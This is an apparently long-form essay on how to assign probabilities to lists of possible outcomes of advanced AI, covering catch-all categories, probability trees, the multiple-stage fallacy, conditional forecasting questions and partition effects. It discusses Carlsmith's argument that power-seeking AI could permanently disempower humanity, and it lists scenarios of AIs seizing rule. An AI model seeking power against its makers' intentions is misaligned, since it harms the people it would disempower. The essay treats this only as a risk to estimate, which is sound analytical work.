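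The original explanation was availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page doesn't come to mind. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against two alternatives, ambiguity and credibility. If the branches are ambiguous, people may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by treating an ignition fault as a battery problem. If the tree looks credible, they may assume it includes everything important. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and separately observed which causes people could think of themselves.

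Each explanation suggests a different remedy for a list of singularity outcomes. If the problem is availability, the author should prompt people to think of more outcomes before they assign numbers. If it is ambiguity, the author should use tighter definitions. If it is credibility, the author should tell readers how the list was made, especially if it was made quickly.

Forecasters can't use the experiment to work out how large the catch-all should be. How far the students fell short depended on which branches were missing, and the psychologists knew which ones were missing because they had removed them. Nobody has the full tree for a singularity. Still, if mechanics can overlook the ignition system, a forecaster who gives 2% to "something else" because nothing else comes to mind should probably raise the figure.

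### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a person can become aware of more possibilities. In their example, someone wondering which film the local cinema is showing tonight at first considers only French and German films, and only thrillers and comedies. They might then realise that the language in each film could be easy or difficult, which is refinement because it splits the possibilities they already had. They might instead realise that the film could be a drama, which is expansion because it adds a genre missing from their list.

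In a list of singularity outcomes, splitting "humans in charge" into democracies and dictatorships is a refinement. Adding a future in which several AI systems share power may be an expansion, if the list had considered only humans in charge, a single AI in charge, or nobody left alive. After a refinement, the old probabilities can stay the same, with democracies and dictatorships adding up to the original figure for "humans in charge". After an expansion, some of the old probabilities have to fall, unless the list had a catch-all category that the new outcome's probability can come from.

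The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such changes. The ratios between the old possibilities should stay the same. If P is a person's probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two old categories A and B that exclude each other and had some probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Someone who thinks a German film is twice as likely as a French one should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. This rule of keeping ratios fixed doesn't apply to a category and its negation. Adding dramas to the list makes "not a thriller" more probable, so its ratio to "thriller" has to change.

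Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to humans staying in charge, 30% to a single AI ruling over surviving humans, and 20% to human extinction, with no catch-all. A colleague points out that several AI systems might share power over surviving humans, and the forecaster gives this 10%. The rule doesn't determine the new category's probability. The old categories share the remaining 90% in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, which gives the middle column of this table. All the figures are invented.

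| Outcome | Before | Ratios fixed | Ratios allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in charge | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| One AI rules, humans survive | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Humans die out | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Several AIs share power, humans survive | not listed | 10% | 10% |

The last column shows why the rule can fail. Suppose the forecaster gave "humans stay in charge" 50% by reasoning that if AI developers stay level with each other, no single AI can take over, so any surviving humans must be in charge. The colleague's suggestion undermines only that last step. The new 10% should then come out of that 50%, which lowers the ratio of "humans stay in charge" to "one AI rules" from 5 : 3 to 4 : 3.

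Steele and Stefánsson give several examples with this feature. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. The affair now rightly seems less likely relative to their being just warm friends. Likewise, when physicists became aware of special relativity and accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in two older ideas, that light always has the same measured speed and that its speed depends on how fast the observer is moving.

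Refinements can also change the ratios. Suppose you realise that the language in a film can be easy or difficult, and you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded. You might then expect a film with easy language, and so a thriller rather than a comedy, even though the list of genres hasn't changed.

A defender of the rule could say that in these cases a person first becomes aware of a new possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this second step would be an odd kind of learning, with nothing to prompt it. They accept the rule where the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. The economists have also loosened the rule themselves. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out something that had seemed possible.

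Fixed ratios are therefore a reasonable default for updating a long list, since re-estimating every category after each addition would take a lot of work. But the forecaster should first check whether the new possibility undermines the reasoning behind any of the old figures.

### Choosing a size

The simplest method is a fixed reserve. An analyst sets aside, say, 10% for unlisted outcomes before assigning any other probabilities, which makes them hard to forget. The figure is arbitrary, however, and it shrinks if new categories draw on it. If each addition takes half of what remains, a reserve of 10% falls to 1.25% after three additions. Three discoveries in a row are evidence that the list was far from complete, so it would be strange to grow more confident with each one that nothing is missing. The analyst can refill the reserve after each addition by scaling down all the named categories.

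Steele and Stefánsson describe a second method, a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the catch-all's probability depends on a person's past experience of overlooking things. An analyst could apply this by collecting old lists of possible outcomes for other technologies and counting how often the actual result was missing. If 3 of 20 lists omitted it (invented numbers), the catch-all would start at about 15%. This figure is based on observable evidence, but it depends on which lists the analyst collects. Lists with broad categories will omit the actual result less often, and no list of singularity outcomes can be checked against a final result yet.

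The third method, which is similar to the fault-tree experiment, is to ask a second group to add outcomes to the analyst's list. The first group then assigns probabilities to the additions. If the additions total 12%, the first group's original catch-all should have been at least 12%, and the analyst still needs to reserve some probability for outcomes both groups missed.

Readers have already done some of this informally. A reader's objection led to the category for simultaneous development in the 2011 LessWrong outline. Another reader suggested that people might leave Earth in every direction at nearly the speed of light before a singularity, so that no disaster could reach them all. The outline has no entry for that scenario. Nobody assigned probabilities to these suggestions, so it's impossible to say how much probability the original version left out.

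A second group helps most if its members think differently from those in the first. People who read the same websites tend to overlook the same things, so if the second group finds nothing to add, that may only show how much the two groups have in common. Where there is a record, I would use it for a starting figure, then raise that figure if the second group finds more than it allows for.

### Two early lists

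Scenario lists from 2011 and 2012 can be partly tested, because we can now see part of the route but not the outcome. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust by rewarding the behaviour they want. Technologies for copying human brains or genetically enhancing human intelligence are far less advanced.

The 2011 outline has held up well so far at the top level, since today's systems fit its "code" branch, but its more detailed levels did worse. It named three planned ways to make such an AI safe: writing out its goals and its way of making decisions by hand, having it work out what humanity would want on reflection, or programming it to do philosophy. It didn't include training a network on human writing and then rewarding good answers. No outcome has arrived yet, so this omission doesn't make the outline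 wrong about which method would lead to a good one. But someone who had divided all their probability among the three listed methods would have left none for the one that companies went on to use.

Even the success at the top level depends on reading "code" generously. People write the program that trains a neural network, but they don't write the rules the network ends up following. If "code" means an AI that programmers design piece by piece, then neural networks arguably needed a new category. An analyst using the record to set a probability for the catch-all would have to decide what each category covers before counting any misses.

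A probability tree posted on the same site in 2012 included an explicit catch-all. Its illustrative probabilities for which transformative event would come first were 1% for friendly AI, 52% for unfriendly AI, 7% for brain emulation, 35% for "doom" and 5% for "other". Whether today's AI falls under "other" depends on what "transformative" means. If it includes systems that already do a good deal of people's work, and those systems are neither clearly friendly nor clearly unfriendly, then the first event was an "other". If only superintelligence counts, no event on the tree has happened yet.

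Two lists from one website are far too few to estimate a miss rate. But they fit the expectation that broad categories leave out less than detailed ones, so a list of specific scenarios probably needs a larger catch-all than a division into three or four broad outcomes.

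## Estimating conditional probabilities as the tree grows

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), drew the 2012 tree that gave 5% to "other". A probability tree is a diagram of successive questions in which each branch's probability is conditional on the branches before it. His first version had only one question, which of five transformative events would come first, and he gave the highest probability, 52%, to unfriendly AI.

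He wanted to extend the tree in both directions by adding questions about what leads to each event and what follows it. One sketch compared outcomes with and without a "private push", in which a safety-minded group outside government spends at least $30 billion on brain emulation within 30 years. Once the tree had hundreds or thousands of nodes, software could vary each input and show which actions would most improve the chance of a good outcome.

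Even the small sketch contained an error. A reader pointed out that the probabilities given a private push should sum to 1, as should those given no push, but they didn't. Muehlhauser himself warned that trees quickly become enormous and that a model can be internally consistent but bear little relation to reality. He also worried that a tree full of made-up probabilities might not help anyone, and he judged the full version too large a project to take on.

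Another reader objected that people can sort possibilities into categories but have no way of finding the total probability of a category. For example, the 52% for unfriendly AI has to cover both an AI from an ordinary company and one from a project that set out to build a friendly AI, though these have different causes. People can estimate the chance of rain without adding up the chances for each pattern of cloud, but they have seen many rainy days and have no comparable experience of a singularity.

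### How many estimates a tree needs

Suppose an analyst asks ten yes-or-no questions about a singularity. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each is an endpoint of the tree. The first question needs only one probability, because the probability of "no" is 1 minus the probability of "yes". The second needs two (one for each answer to the first), the third needs four, and the tenth needs 512, for a total of 1,023. At a minute each, the estimates would take about 17 hours, and an eleventh question would double that.

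If the ten questions were independent, ten probabilities would be enough. But few questions about AI are independent. An analyst can compromise by letting each question depend directly on at most two earlier ones. The first question then needs one probability, the second needs two, and each of the other eight needs at most four, for a total of at most 35.

| Each answer depends directly on | 10 questions | 20 questions |
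|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| At most two earlier answers | 35 | 75 |
| No earlier answers | 10 | 20 |

A diagram of this kind is a Bayesian network. It has one node for each question, with arrows from the questions it directly depends on. The analyst doesn't have to redraw the same endings on every branch, and finds the probability of an endpoint by multiplying one probability from each node. An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and for the value of the results, and Muehlhauser thought he would need one for a larger model.

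The analyst saves work by leaving out arrows. In leaving one out, the analyst assumes that once you know the answers a question directly depends on, the other earlier answers don't help predict its answer. This assumption is often false because two questions share a cause that isn't in the diagram.

For example, a forecaster gives 50% to serious misbehaviour by early AI systems and 35% to a later loss of human control (all numbers here are invented). If the forecaster draws no arrow between them, and so treats them as independent, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5%. Now suppose both depend on whether alignment is hard, which has a probability of 50%. If it is hard, misbehaviour has a probability of 0.8 and loss of control 0.6. If it is easy, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The separate probabilities are still 50% and 35%, but the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5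 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 25%. If early systems do misbehave, the forecaster should therefore raise the probability of losing control from 35% to 50%.

Adding a node for the difficulty of alignment fixes the network and reduces the number of probabilities needed for the three questions from seven to five, but the forecaster has to think of that node first.

### Why later conditions are harder to judge

A question near the start of the tree might be whether companies will double their spending on AI chips within two years, and there are records to consult. A question near the end might be whether people will keep their property, given that AI progress is fast, governments ban the most capable systems, the ban fails, and several AIs end up sharing power. Each condition removes some of the comparable cases. An analyst might start with 40 dangerous technologies, find that governments tried to ban 12 of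 them and that 5 of those bans failed, and have no case at all in which the technology then shared power with anyone. (These counts are invented too.)

The suppositions also get further from ordinary experience. If governments had agreed to a worldwide ban on advanced AI, they would probably have had some reason, such as a disaster, and that would have changed other things as well. The forecaster has to estimate the next probability for a world with that history, without knowing what the history is. People tend instead to picture the present world with a ban added.

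Forecasters get little feedback on these estimates, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. In the *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, people forecast an event twice, once assuming that some other event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored. The last forecast in a ten-question tree depends on nine earlier answers. If each had a 50% chance, that forecast has a 1 in 512 chance of being scored.

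"If B" can also mean two things. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a forecasting product, separates questions about what happens if B turns out to be true from causal questions about what happens if someone chooses to bring B about.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments are cautious about AI with probability 0.3 and careless with probability 0.7. Cautious governments sign a safety treaty with probability 0.8, and careless ones with probability 0.1. Without a treaty, the probability of a good outcome is 0.6 under cautious governments and 0.2 under careless ones. A treaty raises that probability by 0.1 in either case.

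| | Good outcome with a treaty | Good outcome without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If we learn whether there is a treaty | 61.0% | 23.5% | 37.5 points |
| If we bring the treaty about or prevent it | 42.0% | 32.0% | 10 points |

News of a treaty raises the probability that governments are cautious from 30% to 77%, which accounts for most of the 37.5-point increase. A campaigner who gets the treaty signed by luck or pressure hasn't made governments any more cautious, so the campaign adds only 10 points. A forecaster should use the top row, and a donor deciding whether to fund the campaign should use the bottom one. Muehlhauser's private push has the same ambiguity. If we learned that someone had spent $30 billion on safe brain emulation, we would also learn that some people are willing to do so.

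### How errors build up

An endpoint's probability is a product, so errors in the factors multiply. If ten factors are each 20% too high, the result is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times the true value. Ten true probabilities of 0.5 give about 1 in 1,000, while ten estimates of 0.6 give about 1 in 165. For a single question about the future of AI, nobody could say with much confidence whether 0.5 or 0.6 was right.

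Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and the typical size of the sum of n errors grows with √n rather than n. An error of 20% is 0.18 on that scale (the natural logarithm of 1.2). For ten such errors, multiplying by √10 gives about 0.58, a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

Real errors are probably somewhere in between. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve is likely to make the same mistake in several answers. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the typical factor for ten questions is about 3.

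Mistakes near the start of the tree also affect more endpoints. In the ten-question tree, the probability on the first question affects all 1,024 endpoints, while each of the 512 probabilities on the tenth question affects only two. An analyst with limited time should therefore spend more of it on the early questions, which also have the most evidence.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed one path through such a tree and gave a reason for each figure. He asked whether AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Each of his six probabilities is conditional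 on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
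| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His comments show that he tried to condition each estimate on the earlier premises. He gave the fourth premise 65% because, if unsafe systems are tempting to use and safe ones are hard to build, somebody will probably deploy an unsafe one. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humans losing power. But he thought a world that had let things get that bad was in serious trouble, so he settled on 40%.

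Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every premise. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe. It also leaves out other kinds, such as AI that gives power to the wrong people.

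When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in several premises are enough to produce a change of that size. For example, raising each of the first five by 15% (from 40% to 46%, for instance) brings the overall probability to 10.3%.

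Carlsmith invited readers to replace his figure for the first premise with their own. A reader who now gives it 95% and changes nothing else gets an overall probability of 7.5%. But if the reader chose 95% because AI has improved quickly, that progress also leaves less time to make AI safe, so their figure for the third premise should probably go up too.

Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises to check whether the number of steps had affected his answer. He gave 65% to such systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to a catastrophe following. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because he no longer conditioned it on strong incentives. The product is 4.6%, which he also rounded to 5%.

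Before rounding, the three-premise version comes out half a percentage point less probable than the six-premise version. That is inconsistent, because every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three. The gap is well within the rounding of Carlsmith's inputs and makes no practical difference. But it appeared even though he was trying to make the versions agree, and a tree with 1,023 estimates has many more places where such inconsistencies can arise. He said the exercise was a weak check because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

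### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith did this partly because of an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that long chains of conditions push the final estimate down. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates the argument with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

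By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable the previous August. The mistake was to think that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

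Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Considered alone, each stage has a 50% chance of being passed, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, and one who passes four almost certainly is. The correct probability of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%, and after four passes the chance of passing the last two is 81%. A forecaster who knows the chain rule can still fail to raise the later probabilities this far, because imagining four surprising victories is less persuasive than seeing them.

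Several other biases lower the estimate. People prefer middling probabilities, but ten stages must average about 93% each to give a total of 50%. They may also overlook routes that skip a stage, and sceptics have a motive to list more stages. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way and called it "a doomed methodology".

His examples included the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) that his figures were already conditional and that he knew of no plausible second route. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He conceded that it's hard to imagine having really seen the earlier stages succeed, and that the "other"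 ways to fail in his first version had added up to 75%.

Kaufman defended the method in general with the example of conversion funnels. To predict how many people will buy something, a company estimates the share who will go from each step to the next and multiplies the shares. He said this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But companies can count the people at each step, so their conditional probabilities come from data. The example shows that multiplying is harmless when the factors are good, which neither side disputes, but it gives little reason to trust the method when the factors are imagined.

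Carlsmith replies instead that an argument with fewer premises may only leave the conditions unstated, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Some events do need many things to happen, but someone who lists conditions has to show that they are needed. A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* said that the post had shown only that an intelligence explosion might need several things to happen together, and asked for a better account of what they were.

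The disagreement is now mostly about how well people can estimate conditional probabilities. The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying such estimates gives answers that are systematically too low, although its author is only 75% confident that its claims are largely correct. One failed election forecast and one disputed cryonics estimate can't settle the matter. But the psychological mechanism is plausible enough that an analyst should expect a product of many probabilities to be too low unless the later ones are noticeably higher than their unconditional values.

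In a complete tree, the bias can't lower the probability of every outcome, because the endpoint probabilities sum to 1. Probability lost by the outcome at the end of a long path goes to outcomes that branch off earlier. If catastrophe requires six "yes" answers and a single "no" leads to safety, safety will look too likely. An analyst who instead makes safety depend on six successes will tend to overestimate the chance of catastrophe. Splitting one outcome into many alternatives also tends to raise its total probability. The chain rule works in any order, so an analyst can build the tree both ways and compare the totals.

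### Choosing which conditions to ask about

Since most of the 1,023 probabilities would be poor guesses, it makes sense to ask about a few conditions that would change the answer a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events that would change that probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree.

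The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters, most of whom hadn't taken part in the interviews, estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much the forecaster expects the answer to change their probability of extinction.

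A simplified version measures uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of extinction. Say a forecaster gives extinction 10%, so the uncertainty is 0.09. A certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. The forecaster would go up to 30% if it appeared and down to 5% if it didn't. The average squared change is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01, so the question resolves about 11% of the uncertainty. A more dramatic sign, which would raise the probability to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, resolves about 0.7%. (All these figures are invented.)

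The study compared 13 questions from its interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The difference for later dates was larger but not statistically significant. These are the highest scorers from each set.

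| Question | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|
| From the interviews: | |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems restrict many people's assets, votes, movement or access to services | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| From the platforms: | |
| Success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| A long-running public bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |

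The platforms weren't trying to find questions that bear on extinction, so they were easy to beat. The scores also come from only eight people, who spent at most a minute on each forecast and were relatively sceptical of the danger. The experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17%, tended to put more weight on questions about AI capabilities and alignment and less on concrete harms. A list of questions that suits one group may therefore omit the ones that matter most to another.

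The small percentages are still useful. The best question would resolve about 6% of these forecasters' uncertainty, so they didn't expect to learn the outcome from any one of these events. An analyst can drop a question that would resolve only 0.1% without losing much.

McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in a tree to be causal, and didn't ask the experts whether they were. A question that scores well is therefore worth watching, but its outcome isn't necessarily worth trying to change.

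### Checking the estimates

The trees' first questions resolve in 2030, and until then nobody can check whether the forecasters will change their minds as much as they said they would. The institute has scored 38 near-term forecasts from an earlier tournament, but that tested general accuracy, not conditional forecasts. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since put four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the question about extinction.

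People can check whether linked forecasts are consistent without knowing the outcomes, and researchers have done this with language models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. The paper says that such mistakes are the norm for language models, because people query them about one event at a time and the models have no mechanism for making the answers agree.

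*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent such forecasts are. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to either. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A gambler who bet a third of a unit on each range, and a third against their combination, would be sure to gain about 0.011 units.

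The researchers tested 15 models on stock returns. With simple questions about one share on one day, a bettor could make an average sure profit of about 0.002 per unit staked against the model they studied most closely, and about 0.2 against the worst model. Adding questions that linked two shares raised the sure profit by another 0.0024, and questions that linked several days also increased the inconsistency. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

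The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but some of them may have been trained on stock prices from the test period. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome can be perfectly consistent. And forecasting stock returns over a few days is very different from forecasting the fate of humanity. Still, the tests show that inconsistency can grow as questions become more closely linked, as they do in a larger tree.

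*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes several checks for conditional probabilities, and an analyst can run similar ones on human estimates. In the earlier example of fast and slow routes, three estimates together implied a 32% chance that humans lose control. If the forecaster answers 45% to a direct question about losing control, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The arithmetic doesn't show which one, but the forecaster may realise that the 45% included a danger missing from the tree.

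## How the list itself changes the probabilities

A forecaster's probabilities can pass every consistency check and still depend on how the list is divided. Splitting a category into several tends to raise the total probability forecasters assign to it, and merging categories tends to lower it. Sometimes rewording a question alone changes the answer.

### Equal shares

Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to think any possibility more likely than another gives them all the same probability, so each of K categories gets 1/K. This works for a die because everyone agrees that it has six faces and that they are alike, but people don't agree on how many outcomes a singularity has. If the list contains only extinction and survival, extinction gets 1/2. Dividing survival into nine kinds of future reduces that to 1/10, without any new information about AI.

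Two commenters on an online forum argued about this. One said that "all bets are off" once transformative AI arrives, so survival shouldn't be a privileged hypothesis, and anyone who claims no knowledge of superintelligence should put it at 50/50. The other replied that no particular number of survivors is privileged either. If every number from zero up to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely, the probability of zero is tiny. Alternatively, each person could have a separate 50/50 chance of survival. About half of humanity would then live, and extinction would again be practically impossible. (Even with only 100 people, the chance that none survived would be less than 1 in 10³⁰.)

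The first commenter replied that an AI that killed half of humanity made little sense, because major forces tend to wipe out whole species. This is a fair objection to treating each person's survival as independent, but it relies on knowledge of how disasters work, and the original argument was supposed to need none. The commenter conceded that the choice of distribution always matters. The second commenter recommended reasoning about AI in the normal way, with very wide ranges, instead of settling on 50% because something either happens or doesn't.

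Replacing the categories with a numerical scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a transition to superintelligence will take between one and ten years. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. But the same transition could be described by its speed, which would range from 10% to 100% of the transition per year. If every speed is equally likely, that chance is 56%.

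Few forecasters apply the principle deliberately. In experiments, though, people unintentionally move towards giving each listed option an equal probability, and the amount of detail in a description also affects their estimates.

### Naming the parts

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

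P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. If "humans die out" has a support of 2 and "humans survive" has a support of 8, the judged probability of extinction is 2/10, or 20%. (The supports here are invented.)

If we replace "humans die out" with "humans die out because an AI kills them, because someone uses a weapon that an AI designed, or because automated industry ruins the atmosphere", the new description covers no more possibilities than the old one and may leave out other causes of extinction. But it reminds people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about, so its support might rise to 3 and the judged probability to 3/11, or 27%. Listing the three causes as separate items can raise support further. If their supports are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, the total is 4 and the judged probability of extinction is 4/12, or 33%.

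The theory also predicts when people's probabilities will sum to 1. Someone comparing extinction with survival uses the same two supports for both answers, so the answers sum to 1. With three or more categories, people who judge each one separately tend to give probabilities that total more than 1. Checking that "yes" and "no" sum to 1 therefore won't reveal this problem.

Describing one side of a list in more detail can influence the probabilities readers assign. Of the 51 futures with AGI in Bussmann's list, 8 involve human extinction and 43 involve survival, so his readers had much more help imagining survival. A list with 43 extinction stories and 8 survival stories would probably get more pessimistic answers from the same people.

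### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed another mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The number of categories would then affect the probabilities even if people learned nothing from the descriptions. Fox and Clemen call this effect partition dependence, and found that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, including availability and ambiguity, couldn't fully account for it.

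A simple formula shows how large the effect could be:

judged probability = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × share

The belief is the probability the person would give if the list had no influence. The share is the fraction of categories in which the event happens. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are invented, and so is the 20% belief in extinction used throughout this table.

| List | Categories with extinction | Share | Judged probability of extinction |
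|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or survival | 1 of 2 | 50% | 29% |
| Chalmers's four outcomes | 1 of 4 | 25% | 21.5% |
| Bussmann's futures with AGI | 8 of 51 | 15.7% | 18.7% |
| Extinction and nine kinds of survival | 1 of 10 | 10% | 17% |
| Five kinds of extinction and one of survival | 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 39% |

The person's belief never changes, but the last list makes extinction look more than twice as likely as the list above it does. The relative distortion is largest for improbable outcomes. Someone who believes extinction has a 2% probability would report 16.4% on the two-category list, about eight times as much.

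In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. If knowledge raised the weight on belief from 0.7 to 0.9, the gap between the last two rows of the table would shrink from 22 percentage points to about 7. But top experts in decision analysis, who know a great deal about eliciting probabilities, were also susceptible. Nobody has experienced a singularity, so people forecasting its outcomes may be closer to novices.

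The way outcomes are listed can also change the conditional probabilities in a tree. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, give evidence that people divide the possibilities into interchangeable events, remove the ones that the condition rules out, and count what is left. Suppose a list has four outcomes: humans stay in control, or an AI rules and treats them well, neglects them, or kills them. Given that an AI rules, someone who counts this way will put the probability of extinction at 1/3. If the list had split kind treatment into three outcomes, the same person would put it at 1/5.

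### What happened when researchers repeated the experiment

Like the number of items on a list, the grammar of a question can affect the probabilities people assign, because it can suggest how to divide the possibilities. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), which would each get 1/2 if the probability were split equally, while the second suggests seven days, which would each get 1/7.

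Across three questions of this type, 49% of the people who saw the second kind of wording gave the equal share it suggested, compared with 19% of those who saw the first kind. A fourth question tested whether the second wording simply lowers people's answers. It asked how likely the warmest day of the week was to be a weekday, where the equal share is 5/7 if people consider each day separately. The average answer was higher with the second wording (72%) than with the first (61%).

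The original samples were small. The four studies that Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* had 353 participants in total. For their replication, Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online, used the same type of wording for all of each person's questions, and asked the questions in random order. These are the median answers.

| Event | Equal shares suggested | Yes-or-no wording | One-of-many wording | Did the effect replicate? |
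|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/2 or 1/7 | 23.75% | 15% | Yes |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 1/2 or 1/7 | 20% | 15% | On one of two tests |
| IBM's shares rise more than those of 29 other companies | 1/2 or 1/30 | 10% | 5% | No |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 1/2 or 5/7 | 60% | 71% | Yes |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 1/2 or 1/10 | 70% | 50% | Yes |

The job question is closest to what a forecaster does, because people had some evidence. They knew that 10 of 100 applicants would get offers, and they read an extract from a letter that called the applicant cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The question's wording moved the median by 20 percentage points, and both groups' medians were far above the 10% offer rate.

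The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and the one for IBM's shares couldn't be distinguished from chance. About 41% of each group answered close to 1 in 30, so apparently many people who saw the yes-or-no wording were thinking about all 30 companies anyway. Among people who got this question first, the averages were 21.9% and 13.9%, though only one of two tests showed a clear difference. Answering the other questions first may have weakened the effect.

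The original researchers had also offered people a choice between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular company's shares rose most. In 2003, 23% took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other. In the replication the figures were 21.0% and 23.8%, a difference that is in the opposite direction and isn't significant. The original study paid some people according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount. So there is good evidence that wording changes the numbers people report, but little evidence that it changes their choices.

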